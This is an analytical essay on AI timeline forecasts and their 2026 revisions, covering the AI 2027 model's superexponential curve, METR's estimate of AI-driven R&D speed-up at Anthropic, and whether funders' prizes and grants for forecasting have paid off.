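The 2025 model started from METR's time horizons. The horizon at 80% success was then 15 minutes. The forecasters estimated how quickly it was doubling and what horizon a superhuman coder would need, which Lifland put at ten years of human work. They gave roughly 40% of their probability to an exponential curve and a similar share to a "superexponential" one, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. With either curve, they also assumed that better AI would speed up AI research.

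If the first doubling takes $T_0$ months, then $n$ doublings on the superexponential curve take

$$T_0\,\frac{1-0.9^n}{0.1}$$

months. With their central value of 4.5 months for $T_0$, this never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings are needed. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months. If the starting horizon were 15 nanoseconds, the same journey would take 52 doublings but only 45 months. So an AI sixty billion times less capable by this measure would arrive just eight months later. On an ordinary exponential curve it would arrive more than 13 years later.

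The physicist and blogger titotal pointed out this property in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). Since the curve always reaches infinity on the same date, that date depends heavily on the 10% figure, and the first version attached no uncertainty to that figure. titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI research was already about 66% faster than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30%.

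Some of what looked like evidence for the model's forecasts didn't affect them. The write-up fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, but the simulations used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgment. A widely shared graph of the time-horizon forecast didn't come from the model either. titotal's most general objection was that METR's 11 data points couldn't be used to choose between curves that gave very different forecasts. Two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted the points almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

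Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several corrections, including the one about the graph, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Their updated model had medians of 2029 and 2030, with a roughly 25 to 40% chance by the end of 2027. They called their model the least bad one available, and they preferred to guess at important factors rather than leave them out for lack of data. They defended the superexponential curve by arguing that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks.

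That defence is reasonable for people who want the best available forecast, but it changes what the forecast is evidence of. As one reader replied, the forecast amounted to the intuitions of capable forecasters with curves to match, rather than a straightforward extrapolation of a trend. If the milestone does arrive in 2027, this won't show the 2025 curve was right, because a curve that gives nearly the same date from almost any starting point can be close by luck.

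### What moved the forecast in April

In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the reasons. METR had released updated measurements that showed a faster trend, and newly tested models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

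A plain exponential curve shows roughly how much each change mattered. The 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours that April. With 2,000 working hours in a year, reaching three years takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old pace and 48 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year brings that down to 42 months. About three quarters of the shift therefore comes from the doubling time, which METR's data can correct, and the rest comes from Kokotajlo's impression of one model. (The full model reaches the milestone sooner because progress accelerates in it.)

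The model's weak point is the choice of tasks. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, estimates that AI's 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are inexpensive and easy to check than on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of about four. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, the horizon is a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks. A factor of 20 is more than four doublings, or about 17 months at Kokotajlo's pace. Forecasters have to decide which of these kinds of work an Automated Coder must do before they can turn a horizon into a date.

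### Measuring the speed-up directly

In August the group added two other ways to forecast the Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to the milestone, or even whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

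Write $u_0$ for the uplift today, $u^*$ for the uplift at the milestone and $D$ for the time the gain takes to double. The wait is

$$t=D\log_2\frac{u^*-1}{u_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

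| Change | Wait in months |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| Gain doubles every 10 months | 42 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 |
| Uplift today is 1.5 | 26 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 |
| Milestone needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |

An error of a given size matters most in the doubling time. If the doubling time is actually twice the estimate, the wait doubles, whereas overestimating today's uplift by a factor of two adds only five months. But estimates of today's uplift vary so widely that the choice between them can matter just as much. In April, Anthropic staff responding to a survey put the uplift at 4 on average. An earlier METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

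Staff surveys are a poor guide to the size of the gain. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. AI has improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but people may still misjudge how much AI helps them. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, wording and coarse answer options.

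Surveys could still be useful for measuring growth. If staff always report twice the true gain, the doubling time will still be correct. Uplift in the Anthropic surveys went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo corrected for an unusually strong new model, which lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months, and he settled on five months partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. But staff may exaggerate more as they become more excited about AI, which would make the growth look too fast.

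The other new method uses revenue, which companies can count exactly. The group fitted a curve on which the leading company's annualised revenue grows tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it reached the milestone. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that combined revenue at leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of that acceleration occurred because Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, became a larger share of the total. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power companies set aside for customers, so it measures what AI can do only indirectly.

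Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date from time horizons, uplift and revenue. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because he chose the inputs for all three. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but acknowledged that it might have been biased towards its existing views.

It also compared events with the *AI 2027* story and judged in August that progress was at 70 to 90% of the story's pace, up from about 65% in the spring. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the spring figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while uplift was only 17% of what the story had predicted. A reply there pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since moved ahead of the story's predictions. Both points are correct, so a single average of such different measures means little.

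### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The November revision followed METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, and it included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a person-year of work, a small fraction of what the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took.

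METR's main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses of the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

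METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of it. Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These answers came from interviews and informal polls on Slack. If they measured coding uplift accurately, Kokotajlo's formula would put the Automated Coder only four months away, which is a good reason to doubt their accuracy.

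Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Their calculation was roughly 1 plus 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, which is 1.72. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. At that time, Kokotajlo's median arrival date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was about the end of 2028, and Lifland's was about 2030. Both now expect it in 2027.

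They reached the new date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's "research taste", its judgment about which ideas to pursue | July to September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing uplift from each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
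| Run the full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method carries a risk that the others avoid, because it discards almost all of the simulated futures and relies on the rare ones that fit. Those are the right runs to keep if the model was right and events were surprising, but they may fit November for the wrong reasons if the model was wrong about how AI speeds up research. Requiring the runs to also match a smaller speed-up in May moves the date later. The group looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

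### How much of the speed-up is AI's

The estimate of 1.7 depends on METR's guess of 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below 50%. Training compute is what goes into making a model, while research compute runs the experiments that show which ideas work. A company whose researchers have more ideas should buy more research compute to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

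$$L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour, including AI's, and $C$ is research compute. If both double, progress doubles. If only labour doubles, progress is 1.46 times as fast, so AI's labour accounts for 46% of the increase.

If AI caused 46% of the increase to 1.9, the earlier arithmetic puts its contribution at about 1.4-fold instead of 1.7-fold, only slightly above the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt expected for the year. The split between AI and compute also matters for future progress, because a company can't keep multiplying its research compute without more chips and money, whereas better AI researchers can help build their own successors. But Anthropic may have bought the extra compute because AI made its researchers more productive, in which case AI indirectly caused some of the progress that came from compute.

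The same formula explains why Lifland and colleagues found a speedup of 1.7 times so alarming. With research compute fixed, AI would have to multiply research labour by about 2.6 to make overall progress that much faster.

### Modelling, measurement and access

New modelling caused the December revision, and METR's public measurements caused most of the April one. The August revision introduced the most new methods but hardly changed the dates. In November, Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as the single biggest influence, but it is unclear how much of the report's effect came from what only Anthropic could provide.

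Some of the findings were already public. According to Zvi, the documentation for an Anthropic model had estimated that capabilities were growing about 1.7 times as fast as before, or 1.9 times with unreleased models included. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* had found acceleration in three of four public measures, apparently due to models trained to reason before answering. Anthropic's August risk report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

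Access helped more in explaining what had caused the acceleration. METR saw figures on compute, staffing and training efficiency that outsiders lacked, and these helped it rule out training compute as the cause and estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI. People also trusted METR more than the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, asks why anyone needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. One answer is that both companies benefit when investors expect fast progress, while METR takes no payment from either company, although it accepts free use of their models.

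Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted in a statement that this makes the work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR's staff disagreed with each other, and their view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more (NDTV, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*).

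A reader who fully trusted Kokotajlo's August model shouldn't have changed their forecast as much as the group did. Raising the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up from 4% to 50% takes evidence that is 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. An estimate that varies from 1.1 to 2.9 with the method of analysis is probably not that strong. The forecasters must also have lost some trust in their model, which is sensible after a surprise but means that the new date depends more on METR's judgment than on their own modelling.

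It is less clear that the study changed what anyone did. The group now calls for an urgent pause or slowdown, but it had already published proposals for pacing AI development before its August revision. Anthropic has a safety threshold for dramatic acceleration, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company had already crossed an early-warning threshold by July. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold, but attributed the decision to its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. METR may have influenced that decision, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

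### Can a forecaster revise too much?

Frequent revisions can look like a sign that a forecaster is chasing the news. There is a way to test this, at least for a credence in one fixed event, such as the Automated Coder arriving by the end of 2028. As with the 60% credence in Cook's example, a forecaster's possible future credences should average out to the present one. If the credence is $p$ now and $p'$ after the next piece of evidence, it follows that

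$$E\big[(p'-p)^2\big]=p(1-p)-E\big[p'(1-p')\big]$$

If a forecaster gives an event probability $p$, then $p(1-p)$ measures their uncertainty, which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Over a series of revisions, the squared changes in $p$ should on average add up to the total fall in uncertainty. A forecaster whose squared changes consistently add up to more than that is overreacting to news, or moving back and forth for no reason.

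A forecaster might go from 50% to 30%, back to 50% and then to 80%. The squared changes are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.09, which add up to 0.17. Uncertainty falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16, so the forecaster has moved almost twice as much as would be expected on average.

But a perfectly rational forecaster will often do this. All of the excess comes from the return to 50%, which undid the first step. Suppose that at 30% the forecaster was equally likely to move to 50% or to 10%. Moving to 10% and staying there would have produced squared changes totalling 0.08 and a fall in uncertainty of 0.16, a shortfall of 0.08 instead of an excess of 0.08. Since the two paths are equally likely, the average excess is zero. With chance differences this large, it would take about 64 independent questions to detect an average excess of 0.02, and more for questions about AI progress, which are far from independent.

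The group's medians can't go into this formula because they are dates, not credences. The group has published some credences for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noted in August that Kokotajlo had lowered the chance of it arriving by the end of 2027 from 25% to 23%. In November the forecasters' credences in the same event ranged from 35% to 65%. Whichever of these was Kokotajlo's, the squared changes add up to between 0.01 and 0.18, while uncertainty rose by at least 0.04. That fails the test, but any forecaster who thought something unlikely and then heard good evidence for it would fail too.

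Mowshowitz makes the opposite complaint, that people should have updated months earlier. The three revisions in 2026 all went in the same direction, as they would if people were reacting slowly. Three revisions are too few to establish that either, but the group publishes its full distributions, so others can apply the test once the group has covered more questions and more of them have resolved.

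### Forecasts in December 2026

Several prominent people now think there is a substantial chance of very advanced AI before 2028, though they do not all mean the same thing by "very advanced AI".

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | One in three within a year |
| Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | Probably in 2027 |
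| Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Under 50%, but not far under |
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI" | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
| Demis Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years from October 2026 |

Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, gave the forecast on 25 November, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. His forecast is compatible with Hassabis's later date, since "minimal" AGI should be easier to build than a system with every human cognitive ability. Both dates are far earlier than the LEAP experts' median of 2050.

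Mowshowitz warns against both plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027 and plans that assume they won't. Some of these forecasts can be scored soon. If minimal AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2028, someone who gave it a 5% chance will have done better than Legg, but only by a ratio of 2.7 to one. If it has arrived, Legg will have done better by 13 to one.

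## Two funders' decisions about paying for forecasts

Charitable funders paid for much of the forecasting research described so far, so they have had to decide what it is worth. In 2022 the Future Fund, part of the foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about AI. In 2026 Coefficient Giving closed its forecasting fund but kept making some forecasting grants.

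### A price list for changing a funder's mind

The Future Fund announced its AI Worldview Prize in September 2022 and gave entrants three months. It thought it might be wrong about AI in ways that would redirect hundreds of millions of dollars, and it wanted to find out quickly. It also wanted to test prizes as a way of giving money away. The announcement listed three credences, which belonged to Nick Beckstead of the fund, and the values at which the fund would significantly change its thinking:

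| Claim | Starting credence | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | No such prize |
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |

The fund would count AGI as having arrived once programs could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or once AI had transformed the world as deeply as such programs would. Beckstead reached his 20% by blending several rough models, including Davidson's base rate, and described it as fair betting odds.

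An entry could also win a smaller prize of $200,000 by becoming the standard reference on one of the questions, or the standard critique of the fund's position, even if it didn't change any credence. The fund guaranteed only six awards, worth $195,000 in total. It would pay the largest sums only if it learned something that mattered to it, whereas a research grant costs the same whatever the researchers find.

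Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on the announcement, explained how to value a change of belief. Suppose a funder divides its budget between work that is useful if AGI arrives by 2043 and work that is useful if it doesn't, and each doubling of spending on either kind adds the same amount of good. The funder should then give each kind a share equal to the probability that it will be useful. If the funder's credence moves from $p$ to $q$, adjusting the shares to match gives a gain $g$ equal to $D(q\,\|\,p)$, the divergence that McCaslin and colleagues used to score questions. As in Cook's model, the gain from a small shift grows roughly with the square of the shift, so moving a tenth of the way to a threshold gains only about a hundredth as much as moving all the way. Under these assumptions, a gain of $g$ does as much good as multiplying the budget by $e^g$, which is used to calculate the last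 column below.

| Change in the chance of AGI by 2043 | Prize | Price per percentage point | Price per doubling or halving of the odds | Worth as much as a budget increase of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | $500,000 | $50,000 | $430,000 | 3.7% |
| 20% to 45% | $500,000 | $20,000 | $290,000 | 17% |
| 20% to 3% | $1.5 million | $88,000 | $500,000 | 14% |
| 20% to 75% | $1.5 million | $27,000 | $420,000 | 101% |

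On these assumptions, a funder with $200 million to divide should pay up to about $7 million for the move from 20% to 10% and $29 million for the move from 20% to 45%. Even if only a tenth of its spending depended on the date, the figures would be $700,000 and $2.9 million, both more than the prize. The prizes were therefore cheap, provided that the new credence was better founded than the old one. The fund offered the same amount for both moves, although the upward one is worth over four times as much, because a funder that acts on 20% when it should believe 45% badly neglects the work most likely to matter.

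The forecaster Nuño Sempere wanted the fund to pay for each entry in proportion to the information it contained. Under the announced rules, two entries that together pushed a credence over a threshold might earn one prize or none, and someone with evidence on both sides had a reason to leave out one side. The prizes for large changes in credence were already fairly close to what Sempere wanted, at roughly $300,000 to $500,000 for each doubling or halving of the odds. The main difference was that small changes had no set prize.

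Lukas Finnveden noticed a complication in Cotton-Barratt's argument. If a funder is at 50% and the right answer is 60%, the first percentage point of movement toward 60% does the most good, about 18 times as much as the last point by the same measure. A small step can therefore be valuable when the funder is far from the right answer, although the funder can't know that it is far off.

Other commenters doubted that anyone could win. Habryka had read most of the same arguments as Beckstead, reached a different conclusion, and didn't know which of Beckstead's beliefs to dispute. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that academics had already reviewed Open Philanthropy's reports, often critically, apparently without changing the minds of people who relied on them. Davidson replied that he had published responses to each review and the reviews were more favourable than nostalgebraist implied.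 Linch thought three months was long enough for people who already had a counterargument but too short for anyone to develop a new one.

David Johnston raised the more basic problem that the credences might be the wrong target. A funder could learn that a delay of a few years would greatly reduce the danger, yet keep its 15% credence in catastrophe. That finding would probably change its grants more than a move from 15% to 20% would. The fund had no set prize for a finding like that. But it did publish in advance how far a credence would have to move before its plans changed, which hardly any funder of timeline research has done.

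### Whether the entrants had better things to do

A prize uses entrants' time as well as the funder's money. The forum post *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?* (2022) argued that the contest could do harm by drawing people away from solving the alignment problem. Someone could in principle predict everything about AGI perfectly and do nothing to make it safer. The post also predicted that forecasting would reach diminishing returns sooner than alignment work, since forecasters mostly sift existing arguments, and suggested that people learn more about forecasting from working on a problem than about the problem from forecasting.

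The post applied Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a system helps only as much as the system uses that part. If a tenth of alignment work depends on the date of AGI, a perfect timeline can't improve the other nine tenths. Brundage had made a similar argument about policy work the same year. The post added that researchers choose problems better when nobody offers an unusually large reward for one kind of work, particularly in a young field where no authority knows which problems matter.

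One reply was that the information would be very valuable to this funder, which might concentrate almost entirely on AI if it learned that the risk was much higher than it thought. The post's author soon conceded that facts about a specific case would usually outweigh these general arguments. The remaining claim was that more forecasting is wasteful if someone's estimates already favour direct work and no likely evidence would change that. The same test applied to the funder with three plans. A fund that divides its money among several causes has more to gain from a better estimate than a researcher who would work on alignment anyway.

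There is very little evidence on whether the prize displaced safety work. One entrant, porby, had a part-time grant for AI safety work and reported doing all of that work as usual. The contest entry took time from an unrelated business instead, and porby would almost certainly not have written it without a financial incentive. porby also noticed that a later prize gave entrants a reason to keep their ideas secret until the deadline, so that the ideas would look more original, but published anyway. This is one person's experience, and any researchers who put their alignment work aside had less reason to mention it.

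### Open Philanthropy's smaller contest

FTX went bankrupt before the deadline. The Future Fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note to the contest announcement warning that the prizes would very probably never be paid. On 21 November, Schukraft (2022) wrote in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that Open Philanthropy would hold its own contest, partly so that people's work for the first one wouldn't go to waste.

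Open Philanthropy (2023) offered six prizes of up to $50,000, totaling $225,000. Entrants could write about the chance of AGI by 2043 or about the risk of catastrophe if it arrives by 2070. The contest defined AGI as AI that people could quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Judges gave two thirds of the weight to how far an entry changed their beliefs and one third to how well it clarified the concepts, and the contest set no thresholds.

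The judges' own credences in AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, which happen to be the Future Fund's two thresholds. So colleagues at one funder already disagreed by as much as the Future Fund had thought would significantly change its approach. The judges came from both the global health team and the long-term future team, so they weren't all making the same grants. But if people at the two ends of that range recommended similar AI grants, moving someone from one end to the other wouldn't have been worth $500,000.

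Open Philanthropy received 135 entries to its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest. If the average entry took two weeks (a guess), entrants together put in more than five years of full-time work. The prizes averaged about $1,700 per entry. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winners. Ted Sanders, who had entered an essay on the date of AGI, complained that five of the winning essays were about risk instead.

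The exception, by Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, shared first place. It argued that interest rates should rise when investors expect AGI soon, because people who expect AI to make them far richer, or to kill them, have less reason to save. Rates had not risen to match, so it concluded that either AGI was decades away or the markets were wrong. Several readers thought markets were obviously ignoring AGI and that this revealed little about when it would arrive. Matthew Barnett valued the attempt to test the idea but doubted its central prediction, because investors who are excited about AI might save more, which would push rates down.

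A reader asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views. Schukraft answered that the organisation had no single view and that the winning entries had not moved the judges "a ton". The judges had also rewarded some entries for clearly stating an argument that the judges rejected. Zvi Mowshowitz objected that outsiders couldn't tell which arguments had persuaded the judges and which had only clarified a disagreement, so all that effort would probably be wasted. Another reader, ShayBenMoshe, asked whether any entry had changed a judge's mind, and how. The judges could have answered this with little effort by publishing their credences from before and after they read the finalists.

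Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 award, larger than any contest prize, to the Forecasting Research Institute for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament but had since recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later research.

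### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says its Forecasting Fund has been inactive since 30 March 2026, though the organization still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as its AI fund. Its statement does not include a reason. The Forecasting Fund had supported forecasting platforms and tools, research on methods, tournaments, and projects that encouraged people to use forecasts in important decisions.

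Because of the change, a forecasting project now has to compete with other ways of achieving the same goal. A tournament about AI risk, for example, might compete with safety research or policy work rather than another tournament. That could make the grants more useful, as one commenter expected, but a project that helps several causes a little might no longer be any fund's responsibility.

Marcus Abramovitch, who had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year, welcomed the closure but thought it hadn't gone far enough. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Abramovitch (2026) argued that effective altruists had put nearly $100 million into forecasting and could not point to a forecast that had led to a demonstrably better decision. Spending on other causes had moved hens out of cages and, through malaria charities, saved about 200,000 lives. Abramovitch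 thought forecasting survived because effective altruists enjoy it. Funders who make risky bets in the hope of a few big successes also have to stop when the successes don't come.

The $100 million is a rough figure. Open Philanthropy listed 31 forecasting grants worth more than $44 million in mid-2025, and a commenter put the fund's grants for the whole of 2025 at $15.9 million. Even if those totals don't overlap, they add up to only about $60 million, so the rest would have to come from other programmes and funders. Abramovitch also corrected a claim that the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, had received millions. The centre earns most of its income by selling advice to organisations. These problems don't weaken the argument much, because $60 million should also have produced identifiable results.

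### What the Forecasting Research Institute could show

Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, replied in the comments. He said the institute had informed AI companies' policies on handling more capable models, advised senior American national security officials and helped research at British and American government agencies. He couldn't give details of most of this work, but he pointed to citations in the International AI Safety Report and major newspapers. He thought the institute should be compared with think tanks and with providers of public data such as Our World in Data, whose influence is also hard to trace.

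Rosenberg accepted much of the criticism. Experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and the institute hadn't yet identified whom to trust instead. Few people on its panels expected AI to transform the world soon, which made it hard to test that view against others. Its forecasts of policies' effects often didn't fit the choices officials faced. He wasn't sure the research would prove useful enough, but he thought the next few years would provide a lot of evidence about whose forecasts to trust and that AI would make forecasts far cheaper.

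The concession about accuracy makes the confidential examples harder to judge. If a company chose weaker safeguards because the forecasters it consulted expected slow progress, the forecast influenced an important decision but made it worse. When the Swift Centre mentioned its work for AI companies, Abramovitch raised the related concern that helping a company make better decisions could also help it build dangerous AI sooner. Timeline forecasts have certainly influenced people, and Rosenberg mentioned the career advice that 80,000 Hours bases on them. But influence alone is not a benefit, since Elmore had seen people drop good projects because of a forecast.

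Other commenters offered examples from outside AI. One thought that research on how hard it is to grow meat from cells had plausibly moved millions of dollars into better uses, such as campaigns against keeping farm animals in cages. Another was not sure that the research had moved opinion in the right direction.

### One grant programme that cites a tournament

Rosenberg's easiest example to check is a request for proposals that Open Philanthropy published in late 2023. Open Philanthropy offered grants of $300,000 to $3 million for benchmarks that measure how well AI agents do consequential real-world tasks, and spent $25 million before closing the request in July 2024. Rosenberg wrote that the institute had been told the tournament partly inspired the request.

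The request cites the tournament's finding that participants who disagreed about the danger from AI mostly agreed about how fast scores on existing benchmarks would rise, so watching those scores wouldn't settle their dispute. It also mentions early signs from the institute's adversarial collaboration that harder and more realistic benchmarks could change people's minds. Open Philanthropy therefore asked for tests on which a high score would alarm a sceptic and a low score would reassure someone worried.

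This was a sensible response to the pattern of disagreement in the tournament, but it did not depend on anyone's forecast being accurate. It also led Open Philanthropy to pay for measurement rather than more opinions. In its request, Open Philanthropy ruled out surveys of experts and gave the tournament as an example of what it wouldn't fund. A companion request did fund an expert panel, but Coefficient Giving puts that whole programme at $2 million.

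The tournament was probably not decisive, and Open Philanthropy might well have funded much the same benchmarks without it, perhaps a few months later. The request lists several other reasons for wanting new benchmarks, including the surprisingly rapid progress of models such as GPT-4 and complaints from researchers on all sides about existing tests. Ajeya Cotra, who led the work, had also been thinking about how to forecast AI for years.

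A rough calculation shows what the example could be worth. Suppose the tournament made the request 20% more likely, and the $25 million did 25% more good than it would have done elsewhere. The tournament's share of the gain is then

$$\$25\text{ million}\times 0.20\times 0.25=\$1.25\text{ million}$$

which is within the range of what the institute might have paid the forecasters, not counting its own staff's time. Both percentages are guesses, and the second could even be negative. The request itself discusses the danger that better benchmarks would help companies build powerful AI faster, and concludes that the benefits were larger.

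The example is also limited because the forecasting institute influenced a funder, Open Philanthropy, that was already paying for forecasting. Open Philanthropy then gave the institute $100,000 for a benchmark of AI forecasters through the same request. The grant is a tiny part of the $25 million and doesn't suggest anything improper. But Open Philanthropy was unusually ready to listen to forecasters, so its response is weak evidence that a government or a company would do the same.

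### What past grants say about the next one

Some people defended further grants by arguing that past spending is a sunk cost. They are right that a funder should pay for a $1 million project that would do $3 million worth of good, even in a field that has turned $50 million into $5 million worth. But the field's poor record is also evidence that the next project will disappoint.

The strength of that evidence depends on how often successes become public. To use invented numbers, suppose a funder starts with a 50% credence that forecasting is a productive field, in which each large grant has a 30% chance of clearly improving a major decision. In an unproductive field, the chance is 2%. If ten grants produce no such improvement, the funder's credence should fall to about 3%. But if four out of five successes stay confidential, ten grants with no *public* success should lower it only to 36%.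 So Abramovitch and Rosenberg could reasonably draw very different conclusions from the same public record.

Confidential forecasting work may include successes the public can't see. That possibility weakens the case against forecasting, but it isn't evidence that forecasting works, because a field with no successes would look much the same from outside. A funder can learn more than the public by asking to see the confidential work and speaking to the officials who received it, and it can make the next grant depend on what they say.

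The funder also needs to know whether the next grant resembles the earlier ones. A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, another charitable funder, distinguished between grants for more accurate forecasts, new platforms, building forecasting into influential institutions, and widely used public forecasts. The grantmaker saw little value in more accuracy, since hardly any institution would respond differently to a 63% forecast and a 65% one. The grants for institutions looked more promising. At a security think tank that Founders Pledge had supported, most people valued the process more than the forecasts, because it made them ask precise questions and discuss their disagreements openly. The Swift Centre's representative agreed that funders had spent too much on platforms and research, and thought they had neglected direct work with decision-makers. The centre sells that kind of work, so it has an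 interest in this view, but the fact that clients pay for the work is some evidence that they find it useful.

### Evidence that a forecast improved a decision

To show that a forecast changed their decision, decision-makers would have to write down beforehand which option they favour, what they expect to happen, and what credence would make them switch. If the forecast then crosses that threshold and they switch, it probably made the difference, unless other news arrived at the same time. Citations show only that people have read a forecast, and an official's thanks show only that somebody found it helpful.

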